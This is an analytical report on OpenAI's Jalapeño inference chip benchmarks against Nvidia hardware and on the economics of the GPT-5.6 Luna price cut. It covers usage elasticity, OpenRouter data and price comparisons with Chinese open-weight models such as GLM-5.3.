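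The electricity bill is a weaker reason to prefer this measure. Buying the hardware costs much more than powering it, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* calls electricity the dominant running cost of a data center. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB300 running at its rated power would use 14 cents of electricity an hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and operating one costs $2.36 an hour.

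Throughput per chip matters more when chips are scarce or when a buyer is deciding what to pay for each one. Based on the $2.36 estimate, a Jalapeño would have to cost less than about $1.97 an hour, including its share of the data center, to process DeepSeek tokens more cheaply than a GB300 at peak throughput. For Kimi tokens, it would have to cost less than about $1.81. OpenAI has not published its costs. Shan and colleagues note that Broadcom takes a lower profit margin than Nvidia, so a Jalapeño could well be cheap enough.

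Rated chip power also leaves out the rest of the system. The chips in a rack of 128 Jalapeños are rated at about 90 kilowatts in total, but the rack and the neighboring rack of host processors together draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per Jalapeño. Nvidia's racks have overheads too, so this may not change the ranking. When Shan and colleagues counted all the power a data center has to supply, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every scenario. OpenAI also says that Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for a sustained period in the tests. That would improve its efficiency further, but OpenAI gives no measured power for the Nvidia chips for comparison.

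### What SemiAnalysis could check

OpenAI provided all the numbers, though Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis watched InferenceX runs in the lab alongside OpenAI's engineers. They did not run the full suite. Their visit makes it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the results, but they had less chance to find out whether the chip does poorly on tests that OpenAI did not choose.

The biggest gap in the published test is long sessions with many turns, which matter because OpenAI presents Jalapeño as a chip for interactive agents. A coding agent repeatedly reads files, calls tools and returns to the model, so its context grows and the system has to store and reuse a large KV cache. In the published test, each request was a single prompt and a single answer. SemiAnalysis, which makes both tests, prefers its newer one, AgentX, which replays recorded sessions from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude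 Code, including the pauses while tools run. Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño, and warn that systems that do well on the simpler test may do worse on AgentX. Nvidia also favors AgentX and says the simpler test is now in "maintenance mode", though it has an interest in saying so.

The models were also fairly old. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for larger, newer models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are harder to get running well on a new chip. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was wider on OpenAI's own frontier models, but it has not released those figures.

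OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with the fastest specialized inference hardware. In June, it said it wanted Jalapeño to combine the throughput of leading AI chips with latency closer to that of such systems. Cerebras makes one such system, which was already running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Beating Nvidia on latency does not show that Jalapeño comes close to Cerebras.

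OpenAI ran Jalapeño without multi-token prediction, which probably made the chip look worse than it is. With this technique, a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. During decode, the chip can check several draft tokens in little more time than it takes to fetch the parameters once, so every correct guess saves time. In SemiAnalysis's main chart, the competing chips use the technique and Jalapeño does not, yet Jalapeño still leads in almost every scenario. OpenAI labels its own comparisons as single-token prediction, so the Nvidia chips apparently ran without the technique too, and those ratios don't necessarily understate Jalapeño's lead.

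Jalapeño's software was also improving quickly. SemiAnalysis saw throughput more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks. The August figures are probably well below what the chip will eventually reach, though Nvidia's software also improves over time.

### Comparisons with Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Jalapeño is a later chip and uses HBM4, a newer and faster type of memory than Blackwell has, so one would expect it to win. Rubin also uses HBM4, and SemiAnalysis dates its tape-out to October 2025 and Jalapeño's to November, so the two chips are nearly the same age. But Nvidia's Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

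OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Rubin, so Shan and colleagues used figures that the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July for DeepSeek R1. Jalapeño generated more tokens per megawatt than Rubin, even though Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not. The two chips generated about the same number of tokens per dollar of hardware and running costs. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to become cheaper per token than Rubin once OpenAI adds multi-token prediction, which they say typically makes tokens three to five times cheaper. The gain is usually smaller when a chip serves large batches, because it then has less spare arithmetic capacity for checking the predicted tokens.

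I would not put much weight on the exact gap, though the comparison is the best available.

CoreWeave ran its test on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. Both chips had immature software, and DeepSeek R1 is too small to show Rubin's main strengths, which Ibarra and colleagues say are its memory capacity and bandwidth.

Nvidia has since published AgentX results for Rubin. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reports that Rubin has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The figure is for a single speed, and the GB300 may be close to its limit at that speed, as with OpenAI's ratio of 104. Jalapeño appears to have had no public AgentX result by early December, and without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it or Rubin is better for agents.

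### Production and deployment

OpenAI's plans for 2026 sounded larger in June than in August. In June, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described a first deployment at gigawatt scale in late 2026 with Microsoft and other partners, The Decoder reported. By August, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place that year and more in 2027, according to Axios.

SemiAnalysis's schedule is even slower. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving near the end of that year. They give OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts, a tenth of a gigawatt. At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, that would power about 80,000 Jalapeños, not counting power for cooling. OpenAI and its data-center partners planned to collect reliability data through January.

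OpenAI could therefore keep its promise to begin deployment by the end of 2026 by deploying just a few racks, which would do little to reduce its overall costs. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced that deployment has begun, but the deadline has not passed. Delays could also come from outside the chip program. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that on Broadcom's September earnings call, Tan wondered whether customers would deploy chips "on a timely basis" even after Broadcom had shipped them. He was speaking about customers in general, not OpenAI specifically.

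The Decoder relays a report that Broadcom demanded a guarantee from Microsoft to buy 40% of the chips before committing to the first phase. This suggests Broadcom did not want to depend on OpenAI alone for payment, but it is unclear whether Microsoft agreed. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño to other companies. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company expects to have its "hands full" with the chip for a long time. A Microsoft purchase would be compatible with OpenAI's position if Microsoft installed its share in data centers that serve OpenAI's models.

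The production chips may be better than those tested. A revised version, which SemiAnalysis calls the B0 stepping, was already at the factory in August and should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. OpenAI is also developing a second generation and has begun planning a third.

Even so, OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia, because Jalapeño is not designed for training and OpenAI needs more inference capacity than its own chip can provide. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes Jalapeño as a "credible first-party path" alongside other suppliers' chips and says that having a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices down. TechInsights likewise expects the chip to give OpenAI leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. OpenAI could gain that leverage before Jalapeño handles much of its traffic, since Nvidia only has to believe that OpenAI could move some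 work elsewhere.

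## Luna's usage before and after the price cut

Friar's claim that Luna's usage rose tenfold is believable. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, recorded a rise of roughly that size in August 2026. But the price cut was probably not the only cause. A tenfold rise at a fifth of the price also may not have increased OpenAI's profit. The efficiency gains OpenAI published would have covered less than half of the cut.

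### The new prices

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June and released all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on July 9. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the launch prices on his blog. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced lower prices for Luna and Terra on July 30. Sol's price fell on August 21, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. That cut was a promotion due to last until at least November 21.

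| Model | At launch | From July 30 | From August 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |

The first price in each pair is for a million tokens of input, the text the model reads, and the second is for a million tokens of output. Using Luna to sort 10 million customer emails, with 500 tokens in each email and a 20-token label written for each, would have cost $6,200 at the launch price. Since July 30 it has cost $1,240.

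OpenAI did not change the prices or usage allowances of its ChatGPT and Codex subscriptions, but Luna and Terra began to use fewer credits in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Subscribers could therefore use Luna far more for the same monthly fee.

### Whether efficiency paid for the cut

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. It had described the engineering a day earlier in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its models. This and other kernel improvements reduced the total cost of serving by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on speculative decoding, which resembles multi-token prediction but uses a separate, smaller draft model. Those experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

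If the two gains multiply, a token costs 0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70 of what it did before, or about 30% less. OpenAI could then have cut Luna's input price from $1 to 70 cents and kept the same percentage margin, but it cut the price to 20 cents.

Even 30% is a generous estimate for Luna. OpenAI describes both gains in connection with Sol, and the experiments used Sol's own draft model. Speculative decoding speeds up only output, so it saves little on a job like the email sorting, where nearly all the tokens are input. OpenAI also doesn't say when it made the improvements, and if some were in place by July 9, the launch price may already have reflected them.

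The uneven size of the price cuts is another reason to doubt that efficiency explains Luna's. OpenAI used Sol to illustrate the savings but did not cut its price on July 30. Instead, it offered a Fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In August, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by 33%. Those cuts and Terra's 20% cut are close to the reported savings, while Luna's is far larger.

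OpenAI may have made savings beyond the two gains it published figures for. It says that better load balancing, which spreads requests so that no hardware sits idle, "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models. But for the cost of a Luna token to fall by the full 80%, load balancing and any other savings would have had to remove about 71% of the cost that remained after those two gains. Jalapeño contributed nothing, since OpenAI had not yet deployed it.

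A high launch price is a simpler explanation. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the model as roughly equivalent to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families, and lists GPT-5.4 nano at $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. Luna therefore launched at about five times the price of the model it replaced, and three weeks later OpenAI cut the price to almost exactly the old level. Luna is a better model than its predecessor and may cost more to run, so the launch price was not necessarily unreasonable, but it probably left OpenAI a lot of room for a cut. If serving Luna originally cost less than about 29% of the launch price, OpenAI could charge 80% less after a 30% saving and still cover its serving costs.

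OpenAI also had good reason to give up some of that margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, and that customers had lately seemed more interested in price than in the best model. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) links the cut to cheaper Chinese rivals. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* notes that Google had introduced two low-cost models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, days before the cut. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, was also promoting its models as a cheaper alternative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. Constellation Research's analyst note, *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, interprets the cut as a sign that AI companies had stopped expecting businesses to tolerate inflated token costs.

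Most likely, OpenAI priced Luna well above cost at launch, found that the market for cheap models was moving quickly, and gave up much of its margin. The efficiency gains offset some of the lost margin. OpenAI could show otherwise by publishing what it cost to serve a million Luna tokens on July 9 and on July 30.

### What a tenfold rise is worth

Hu does not specify what Friar meant by usage. The simplest reading is that customers were paying for ten times as many tokens, in the same mix of input and output. At a fifth of the old price, revenue from Luna would then have doubled (10 × 0.2 = 2). Fivefold growth in usage would have left revenue unchanged.

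Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to a price with its elasticity. If elasticity is constant, an increase in quantity by a factor of 10 when the price falls by a factor of 5 implies

10 = 5^ε, so ε = ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43.

An elasticity above 1 means that customers spend more in total after a price cut. Below 1, they buy more tokens but spend less.

Doubled revenue does not guarantee a higher profit, because OpenAI also has to process ten times as many tokens. Set the old price at 1 and let c be the cost of serving a token, as a fraction of that price. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving, was 1 − c for each unit of the old volume. After the cut it is 10 × (0.2 − c), or 2 − 10c. It has risen only if

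2 − 10c > 1 − c, which means c < 1/9, or about 11%.

For Luna, that is 11 cents per million input tokens and 67 cents per million output tokens. The table assumes that Luna brought in $100 before the cut and $200 after it, and shows how much depends on a number that OpenAI keeps private.

| Serving cost as a share of the old price | Gross profit before | Gross profit after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95 | $150 |
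| 11.1% | $89 | $89 |
| 15% | $85 | $50 |
| 20% | $80 | $0 |
| 25% | $75 | −$50 |

If the serving cost fell by 30% at the same time as the price, the threshold is easier to meet. Gross profit after the cut becomes 2 − 7c, which is higher than before if the original cost was below about 17% of the original price.

OpenAI may well have met the threshold. By the autumn it was selling Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, for $0.10 and $0.50, about a tenth of what Luna cost at launch. Unless it sells that model at a loss, it can serve a small model for less than 11% of Luna's launch price. But GPT-6 Luna is a different, later model, and companies sometimes sell at a loss to win customers.

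A change in the mix of tokens could also make the calculation wrong. Agents repeatedly send the model the same instructions and history, and OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal input price for text it has already processed and stored, or "cached". If 80% of Luna's tokens in July were fresh input and 20% were output, a million tokens would have brought in $2.00 at the launch prices. If agents then shifted the mix to 70% cached input, 20% fresh input and 10% output, a million tokens would bring in only 17 cents at the new prices. Ten times as many tokens would then produce about 13% less revenue than before.

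The algebra also leaves out revenue OpenAI may have lost on other work. In its engineering post, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models is growing faster than capacity. A chip serving Luna requests cannot serve Sol at the same time. If OpenAI had to turn away or slow down better-paying work to make room for Luna, the tenfold rise cost more than its electricity and hardware bills suggest.

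### Other reasons for usage to rise

Luna had been generally available for only three weeks when its price fell. Developers need time to test a new model and move their software over to it, so some growth would have come anyway. Even a modest amount of it changes the picture considerably:

| Growth Luna would have had without the cut | Growth left for the cut to explain | Implied elasticity | Luna revenue compared with keeping the old price |
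|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 1.43 | Twice as high |
| 1.5× | 6.7× | 1.18 | A third higher |
| 2× | 5× | 1.00 | The same |
| 3× | 3.3× | 0.75 | A third lower |

Luna is a new model, so its use could plausibly have doubled between July and September even at the launch price. If so, the price cut brought OpenAI no additional revenue.

Some customers will also have switched to Luna from OpenAI's more expensive models. OpenAI encouraged this in its announcement by suggesting that customers use Sol to plan software and Luna to write the code and run the tests. For every million output tokens moved from Sol to Luna at the July 30 prices, OpenAI's revenue fell from $30 to $1.20. Those tokens appear as growth in Luna's usage figures, but OpenAI would have to sell 25 million Luna output tokens to replace the revenue from one million of Sol's.

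With the lower credit charge after July 30, subscribers who kept reaching their plan's usage limits with Luna in Codex could also use several times as many tokens without paying more. Codex was gaining millions of users that month as well. Both would raise Luna's token count, but the lower credit charge would do so without adding revenue.

The largest complication is ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) on August 6 that Luna would become the default model that week for people on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, and that they would get unlimited text chats the following week. OpenAI says that a billion people use ChatGPT every week. If Friar's figure includes their conversations, the tenfold rise has little to do with the price cut, since Free users never paid for tokens. She probably left them out, because she was talking about what businesses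 pay, and hundreds of millions of new users would likely have raised Luna's usage by much more than ten times.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the price cut by first offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups. Nothing it has published suggests that it did. The next best evidence would be daily counts of billed tokens, with subscriptions and ChatGPT shown separately.

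### OpenRouter's token counts

OpenRouter comes closest to providing such a comparison. It ran a promotion on GPT-5.6 and published the results in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. From July 27 to August 14, developers who bought Luna or Terra through the marketplace paid half of OpenAI's list price. OpenAI cut its list prices for both models on the fourth day, so for most of the promotion Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less. Sol stayed at full price, which makes it a useful control.

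OpenRouter compared average daily tokens during the promotion with those from July 8 to 26. Multiplying the growth in tokens by the discounted price gives a rough estimate of how customers' spending changed:

| Model | Price during most of the promotion, relative to launch | Growth in daily tokens | Estimated change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8× | 1.4× |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6× | 2.2× |
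| Sol | 100% | 1.1× | 1.1× |

All three models came out on the same day, yet Sol's use grew by only 11%. This suggests that ordinary adoption of a new model was a small part of Luna's growth, at least on OpenRouter. Sol is an imperfect comparison, because developers tend to try a flagship immediately and may take longer to try the cheapest model. But Sol's use also jumped when it got its own 50% discount on August 17. These numbers are strong evidence that price matters a great deal to developers on OpenRouter.

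A 13.8-fold rise in use at a tenth of the price implies an elasticity of about 1.14 for Luna, though, which is lower than the 1.43 from Friar's figures. Terra's is about 1.9. At 1.14, OpenAI's 80% cut alone would have raised Luna's use a little more than sixfold and revenue by about 25%.

Usage after August 14 is harder to explain by price. The combined daily volume of Luna and Terra was 38% higher over the next six days than during the promotion, even though the price of both models had doubled, back to OpenAI's list price. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used either model during the promotion were still using one, so those who stayed must have been much larger than average. A summary of a thread by OpenRouter on X likewise attributes much of the volume to a few very large customers. They may have tried the models because of the discount and kept them because they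 worked well, or they may have been moving over anyway.

Those six days are also the best check on Friar's claim, because developers were paying the same $0.20 and $1.20 as OpenAI's direct customers. The two models' combined use was 8 to 19 times its July level, depending on how the tokens were divided between them. Friar's claim of a tenfold increase for Luna falls within that range.

OpenRouter's customers, however, can switch models more easily than most. The marketplace is designed for switching, and a developer there can often replace one model with another by changing a line of code. A bank that has spent months testing a model before using it with customers' accounts will not switch just because another one has become cheaper. OpenAI's direct customers therefore probably responded less strongly to the price cut, or at least more slowly.

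### Rivals' prices since July

Luna's price advantage over other American companies' small models did not last long. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input and $5 for output when it came out in October 2025. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 and $0.50, the same as GPT-6 Luna, and Meta set the same prices in November for its smallest model, Muse Ember. Willison (2026) had already called the release of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within about an hour of each other the start of "a new price war". Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, still costs 15 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna.

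In late October, OpenAI's rate card for large business customers still listed the original Luna at its July price of $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, next to GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI does not appear to have changed either model's prices by early December. GPT-6 Luna therefore costs 90% less for input and about 92% less for output than the original Luna did at launch. The 80% cut Friar cited was the first and larger of two reductions, so the newer model is the better basis for comparing prices today.

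Models with the same token price can cost customers very different amounts, because some write many more tokens than others to solve the same problem. Willison reproduces a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that compares the three cheap models by cost per task. Meta's Muse Ember, at its second-highest setting, scored about 34 on the firm's intelligence index and cost roughly 12 cents per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached a similar score for about 25 cents. GPT-6 Luna cost about 10 cents but scored only 23.5. By that measure, Meta had the best offer in November.

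These later cuts make it more likely that competition drove the July cut. Three companies with different models, hardware and engineers are unlikely to have identical costs, but each can see what the others charge.

### Friar's Jevons argument

Friar argues that cheaper models should be good for OpenAI. The day after the cut, she wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that "when the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing". In her account, more customers then bring in more revenue, which pays for research and data centers that make the models better and cheaper still. In her August essay, she called the idea by its usual name, Jevons paradox, and listed kinds of work that would become practical, such as reviewing every contract a company signs or preparing a tailored analysis for each of its customers.

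The Jevons paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption because people would find many new uses for cheaper steam power. For OpenAI, the resource is computing power. If each token takes 30% less computing, total computing use rises once people use more than about 1.4 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.7). Luna's usage rose tenfold, so Luna alone far exceeded that threshold.

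But Jevons was writing about a whole country's coal use, so a similar test for AI has to cover the whole market. If a developer moves a million tokens from Terra or a Google model to Luna, Luna's token count rises but the market total stays the same. The total amount of computing may even fall, since a small model needs less per token.

OpenRouter's figures partly support Friar. Luna and Terra went from 0.7% of all tokens on the marketplace to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain in share came from other companies. Most of those companies still processed more tokens than before, although Anthropic did not. The others lost share because the market grew faster than they did, so at least some of the new Luna and Terra use was probably work nobody had been doing with AI before. Similarly, Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, said in OpenAI's announcement that Luna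 made possible uses that Replit had not expected to build for a long time. But OpenAI picked that testimonial, and a promotion lasting less than three weeks cannot show what customers will do over several years.

The best academic evidence is less encouraging. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies prices and usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Many open-weight models are available from several providers at once, so the paper could track how usage shifted when one provider changed its price from one day to the next while the model stayed the same. It estimates price elasticities just above 1.

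That estimate includes customers who moved from one provider of a model to another. When all providers cut the price together, customers don't have that reason to switch, so demand across the market should respond less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. They call the estimates preliminary and acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. Their data also end in 2025, before agents became such heavy users of tokens. Over a longer period, companies can redesign their work around cheap models, which estimates based on day-to-day price changes would not capture.

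Friar's argument also requires the price cut to increase revenue as well as use, because revenue pays for the next round of investment in her cycle. That means an elasticity above 1, after allowing for growth that would have happened anyway and for sales lost by OpenAI's other models. The public figures for Luna are consistent with an elasticity above or below 1. The enterprise revenue growth she reported in the same talk cannot resolve the question, because it compares June with July and the lower price applied only to the last two days of July.

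## Price lists: Luna against Chinese open-weight models on cloud platforms

The price lists support Friar's comparison with GLM-5.3. In September 2026, cloud companies charged seven times as much for GLM-5.3 input as OpenAI charged for Luna input, and nearly four times as much for output. But GLM-5.3 is a stronger model than Luna, and expensive for an open-weight model. Z.ai also sold a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that cost less per token than Luna and scored higher on independent tests.

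### What the sellers charged in September

Friar's words "on a cloud layer" limit the comparison to what cloud providers charge for GLM-5.3, which can differ from Z.ai's own price. Luna's price varies much less, because OpenAI controls the weights. OpenAI cut the price on July 30, and Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, made the same cut that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

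These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model and seller | Date of price | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI | Late August | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Luna, Amazon Bedrock | From July 30 | 0.20 | – | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | September 8 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| GLM-5.3, Cloudflare | Undated | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| GLM-5.3, Doubleword, immediate | Undated | 1.40 | 0.28 | 4.40 |
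| GLM-5.3, Doubleword, within 24 hours | Undated | 0.70 | 0.14 | 2.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch promotion | Until September 9 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, regular price | From September 9 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | August | 0.14 | – | 0.27 |

AWS announced only the percentage cut, so the Bedrock row assumes that Amazon had matched OpenAI's launch price. Z.ai's rates appear in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*, a comparison of the two models. Z.ai did not raise its rates from the previous version, according to a VentureBeat report listed by the news aggregator Techmeme. Cloudflare, an American cloud company, and Doubleword, which specializes in work that can wait, charge the same as Z.ai for immediate answers. A customer saves no money by switching among the three unless the job can run overnight.

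Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published prices for GLM-5.3. Its hosts include specialists such as Baseten and Crusoe. A business that buys all its computing from one of the three big clouds may therefore need another supplier to use the model, while Amazon and Microsoft both sell Luna.

The table leaves out two OpenAI surcharges. When a prompt is longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. Storing text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. Even with both surcharges, Luna's input costs 50 cents and its output $1.80, far below the price of GLM-5.3.

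### Blended prices

A blended price combines the input and output rates in the proportions that a job uses. For three input tokens to one output token, the formula is

blended price = (3 × input price + 1 × output price) ÷ 4.

At three input tokens for every output token, Luna costs (3 × $0.20 + $1.20) ÷ 4 = $0.45 per million tokens. GLM-5.3 costs (3 × $1.40 + $4.40) ÷ 4 = $2.15, or 4.8 times as much. A job with more output than input, such as drafting product descriptions from short notes, might use three output tokens for every input token. At that ratio, Luna costs $0.95 per million tokens and GLM-5.3 costs $3.65.

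Artificial Analysis uses a token mix closer to an agent's, with seven cached input tokens and two fresh input tokens for each output token. The last column is based on that mix.

| Model | 3 input : 1 output | 1 input : 3 output | 7 cached : 2 input : 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $0.45 | $0.95 | $0.17 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2.15 | $3.65 | $0.90 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch promotion | $0.12 | $0.21 | $0.05 |
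| GLM-5.3-Flash, regular price | $0.24 | $0.41 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | $0.17 | $0.24 | – |

Luna is cheaper than GLM-5.3 for input, cached input and output, so it is cheaper for any mix of tokens. This is due to the July price cut. At launch, Luna's blended price for the first mix was $2.25, slightly more than the $2.15 Z.ai then charged for GLM-5.2.

The two smaller Chinese models were cheaper than Luna in every mix for which there are prices. Willison wrote in August that DeepSeek's model might be the best value for its intelligence of any then available. GLM-5.3-Flash was half price until the day after Friar's talk, according to eesel AI's *GLM-5.3 Flash review*. Even its regular price was below Luna's for fresh input and output. Cloudflare offers it at that regular price, so the comparison also holds for customers who don't buy directly from Z.ai.

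Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash are much closer in price in long agent sessions, which consist mostly of cached input, because Luna's cached input costs a third less. When Artificial Analysis tested GLM-5.3 for its current index, the model processed 10.3 billion input tokens and generated 135 million output tokens, about 1.3% as many. If 90% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output, a million tokens cost about 5 cents with Luna or with GLM-5.3-Flash at its regular price, and 40 cents with GLM-5.3.

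### From tokens to finished tasks

Models need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so SemiAnalysis calls cost per task, rather than cost per token, the "true north star metric" for pricing them. Artificial Analysis estimates cost per task by running each model through a set of tests, counting the tokens and applying the seller's rates. It revised its tests several times in 2026, which changed both scores and costs, so only results from the same or neighboring versions are comparable. The results below are from the version used in August and early September, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

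| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, regular price | 57 | $0.09 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch promotion | 57 | $0.045 |
| Luna | 52 | About $0.04 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the costs for GLM-5.3 and for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Qubrid, which hosts models, reports the regular cost of GLM-5.3-Flash. Luna's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. Its cost of about 4 cents is an estimate, calculated by applying an 80% price cut to the 21 cents that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported in July.

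GLM-5.3 therefore cost about 16 times as much per task as Luna, a much wider gap than in the price lists. But on the day Friar spoke, GLM-5.3-Flash scored five points higher than Luna at almost the same cost per task. Once the promotion ended, it cost about twice as much per task as Luna. Its tokens are usually cheaper than Luna's, so it must have used considerably more of them.

Artificial Analysis was also introducing a harder version of the index with more agent work, on which GLM-5.3 scored 45, cost $2.01 per task and wrote an average of 71,000 tokens. On a slightly later revision, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives Luna a score of 37, an average of 41,000 tokens and a cost of 18 cents per task, one-eleventh of GLM-5.3's cost.

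Output accounts for about 31 cents of GLM-5.3's $2.01 cost and 5 cents of Luna's 18 cents. Almost all the rest is for input, and GLM-5.3's cached input costs 13 times as much as Luna's. Luna also took a little over four minutes per task, compared with about 15 for GLM-5.3. Customers who can accept a weaker result can lower Luna's reasoning setting. At "high", two steps below the maximum, Luna scored 32 and cost 4 cents.

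### Whether the models are equals

Luna and GLM-5.3 hold different positions in their makers' product ranges. OpenAI's documentation compares Luna to its earlier "nano" models, while Cloudflare describes GLM-5.3 as Z.ai's flagship for coding agents. GLM-5.3 scored eight points higher than Luna on both versions of the index. Weaker models normally cost less, so Friar's comparison is less informative about OpenAI's efficiency than a comparison of similar models would be.

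Luna is more capable than its "nano" label suggests. Its score of 37 was one point below that of Claude Sonnet 5, a much more expensive Anthropic model that cost $5.09 per task. Luna also accepts images, so it can work directly from a scanned invoice, while GLM-5.3 reads only text.

The index combines ten tests with different scoring, so its scores are not strictly success rates, but treating them that way gives a rough estimate of when GLM-5.3's extra eight points are worth paying for. For 100 tasks, Luna would cost $18 and fail 63 times, while GLM-5.3 would cost $201 and fail 55 times. GLM-5.3 would avoid eight failures for an extra $183, or about $23 each. It would be the better buy if finding and repairing a failure cost more than that, which is about 23 minutes of work at $60 an hour. Luna would still be far cheaper for sorting messages, where an occasional mistake costs little.

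OpenCode, a coding tool that works with many models, counted 635,000 Luna users and 307,000 GLM-5.3 users between August 4 and September 28. Luna's much lower price could explain the difference. About 55% of Luna's users returned after a week, against 54% for GLM-5.3, which suggests that developers found both useful.

OpenAI's claims about cost per task do not mention Chinese models. In its July 30 announcement, OpenAI said that Luna performed about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. It also said that Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost nearly 99% lower. Savings of that size are believable, since Luna cost 96% less than Claude Sonnet 5 in independent tests. But these comparisons are with expensive American models, so they do not help a buyer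 choose between Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash.

### What the price lists leave out

The strongest reasons to choose open weights, such as keeping records inside the organization, have little to do with the price per token. A hospital or bank can do this by running the model on its own machines. If it buys the same model from a cloud provider, it loses much of that advantage because its prompts go to another company, though it can still choose which one. OpenAI charges 10% above its normal rates for regional processing, which it offers to customers who need their data to stay in a particular place.

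Another advantage of open-weight models is that a company can fine-tune them, which means training them further on its own documents, for example to make them use the firm's categories consistently. OpenAI does not support fine-tuning for Luna, and by November it had closed its fine-tuning service to new users.

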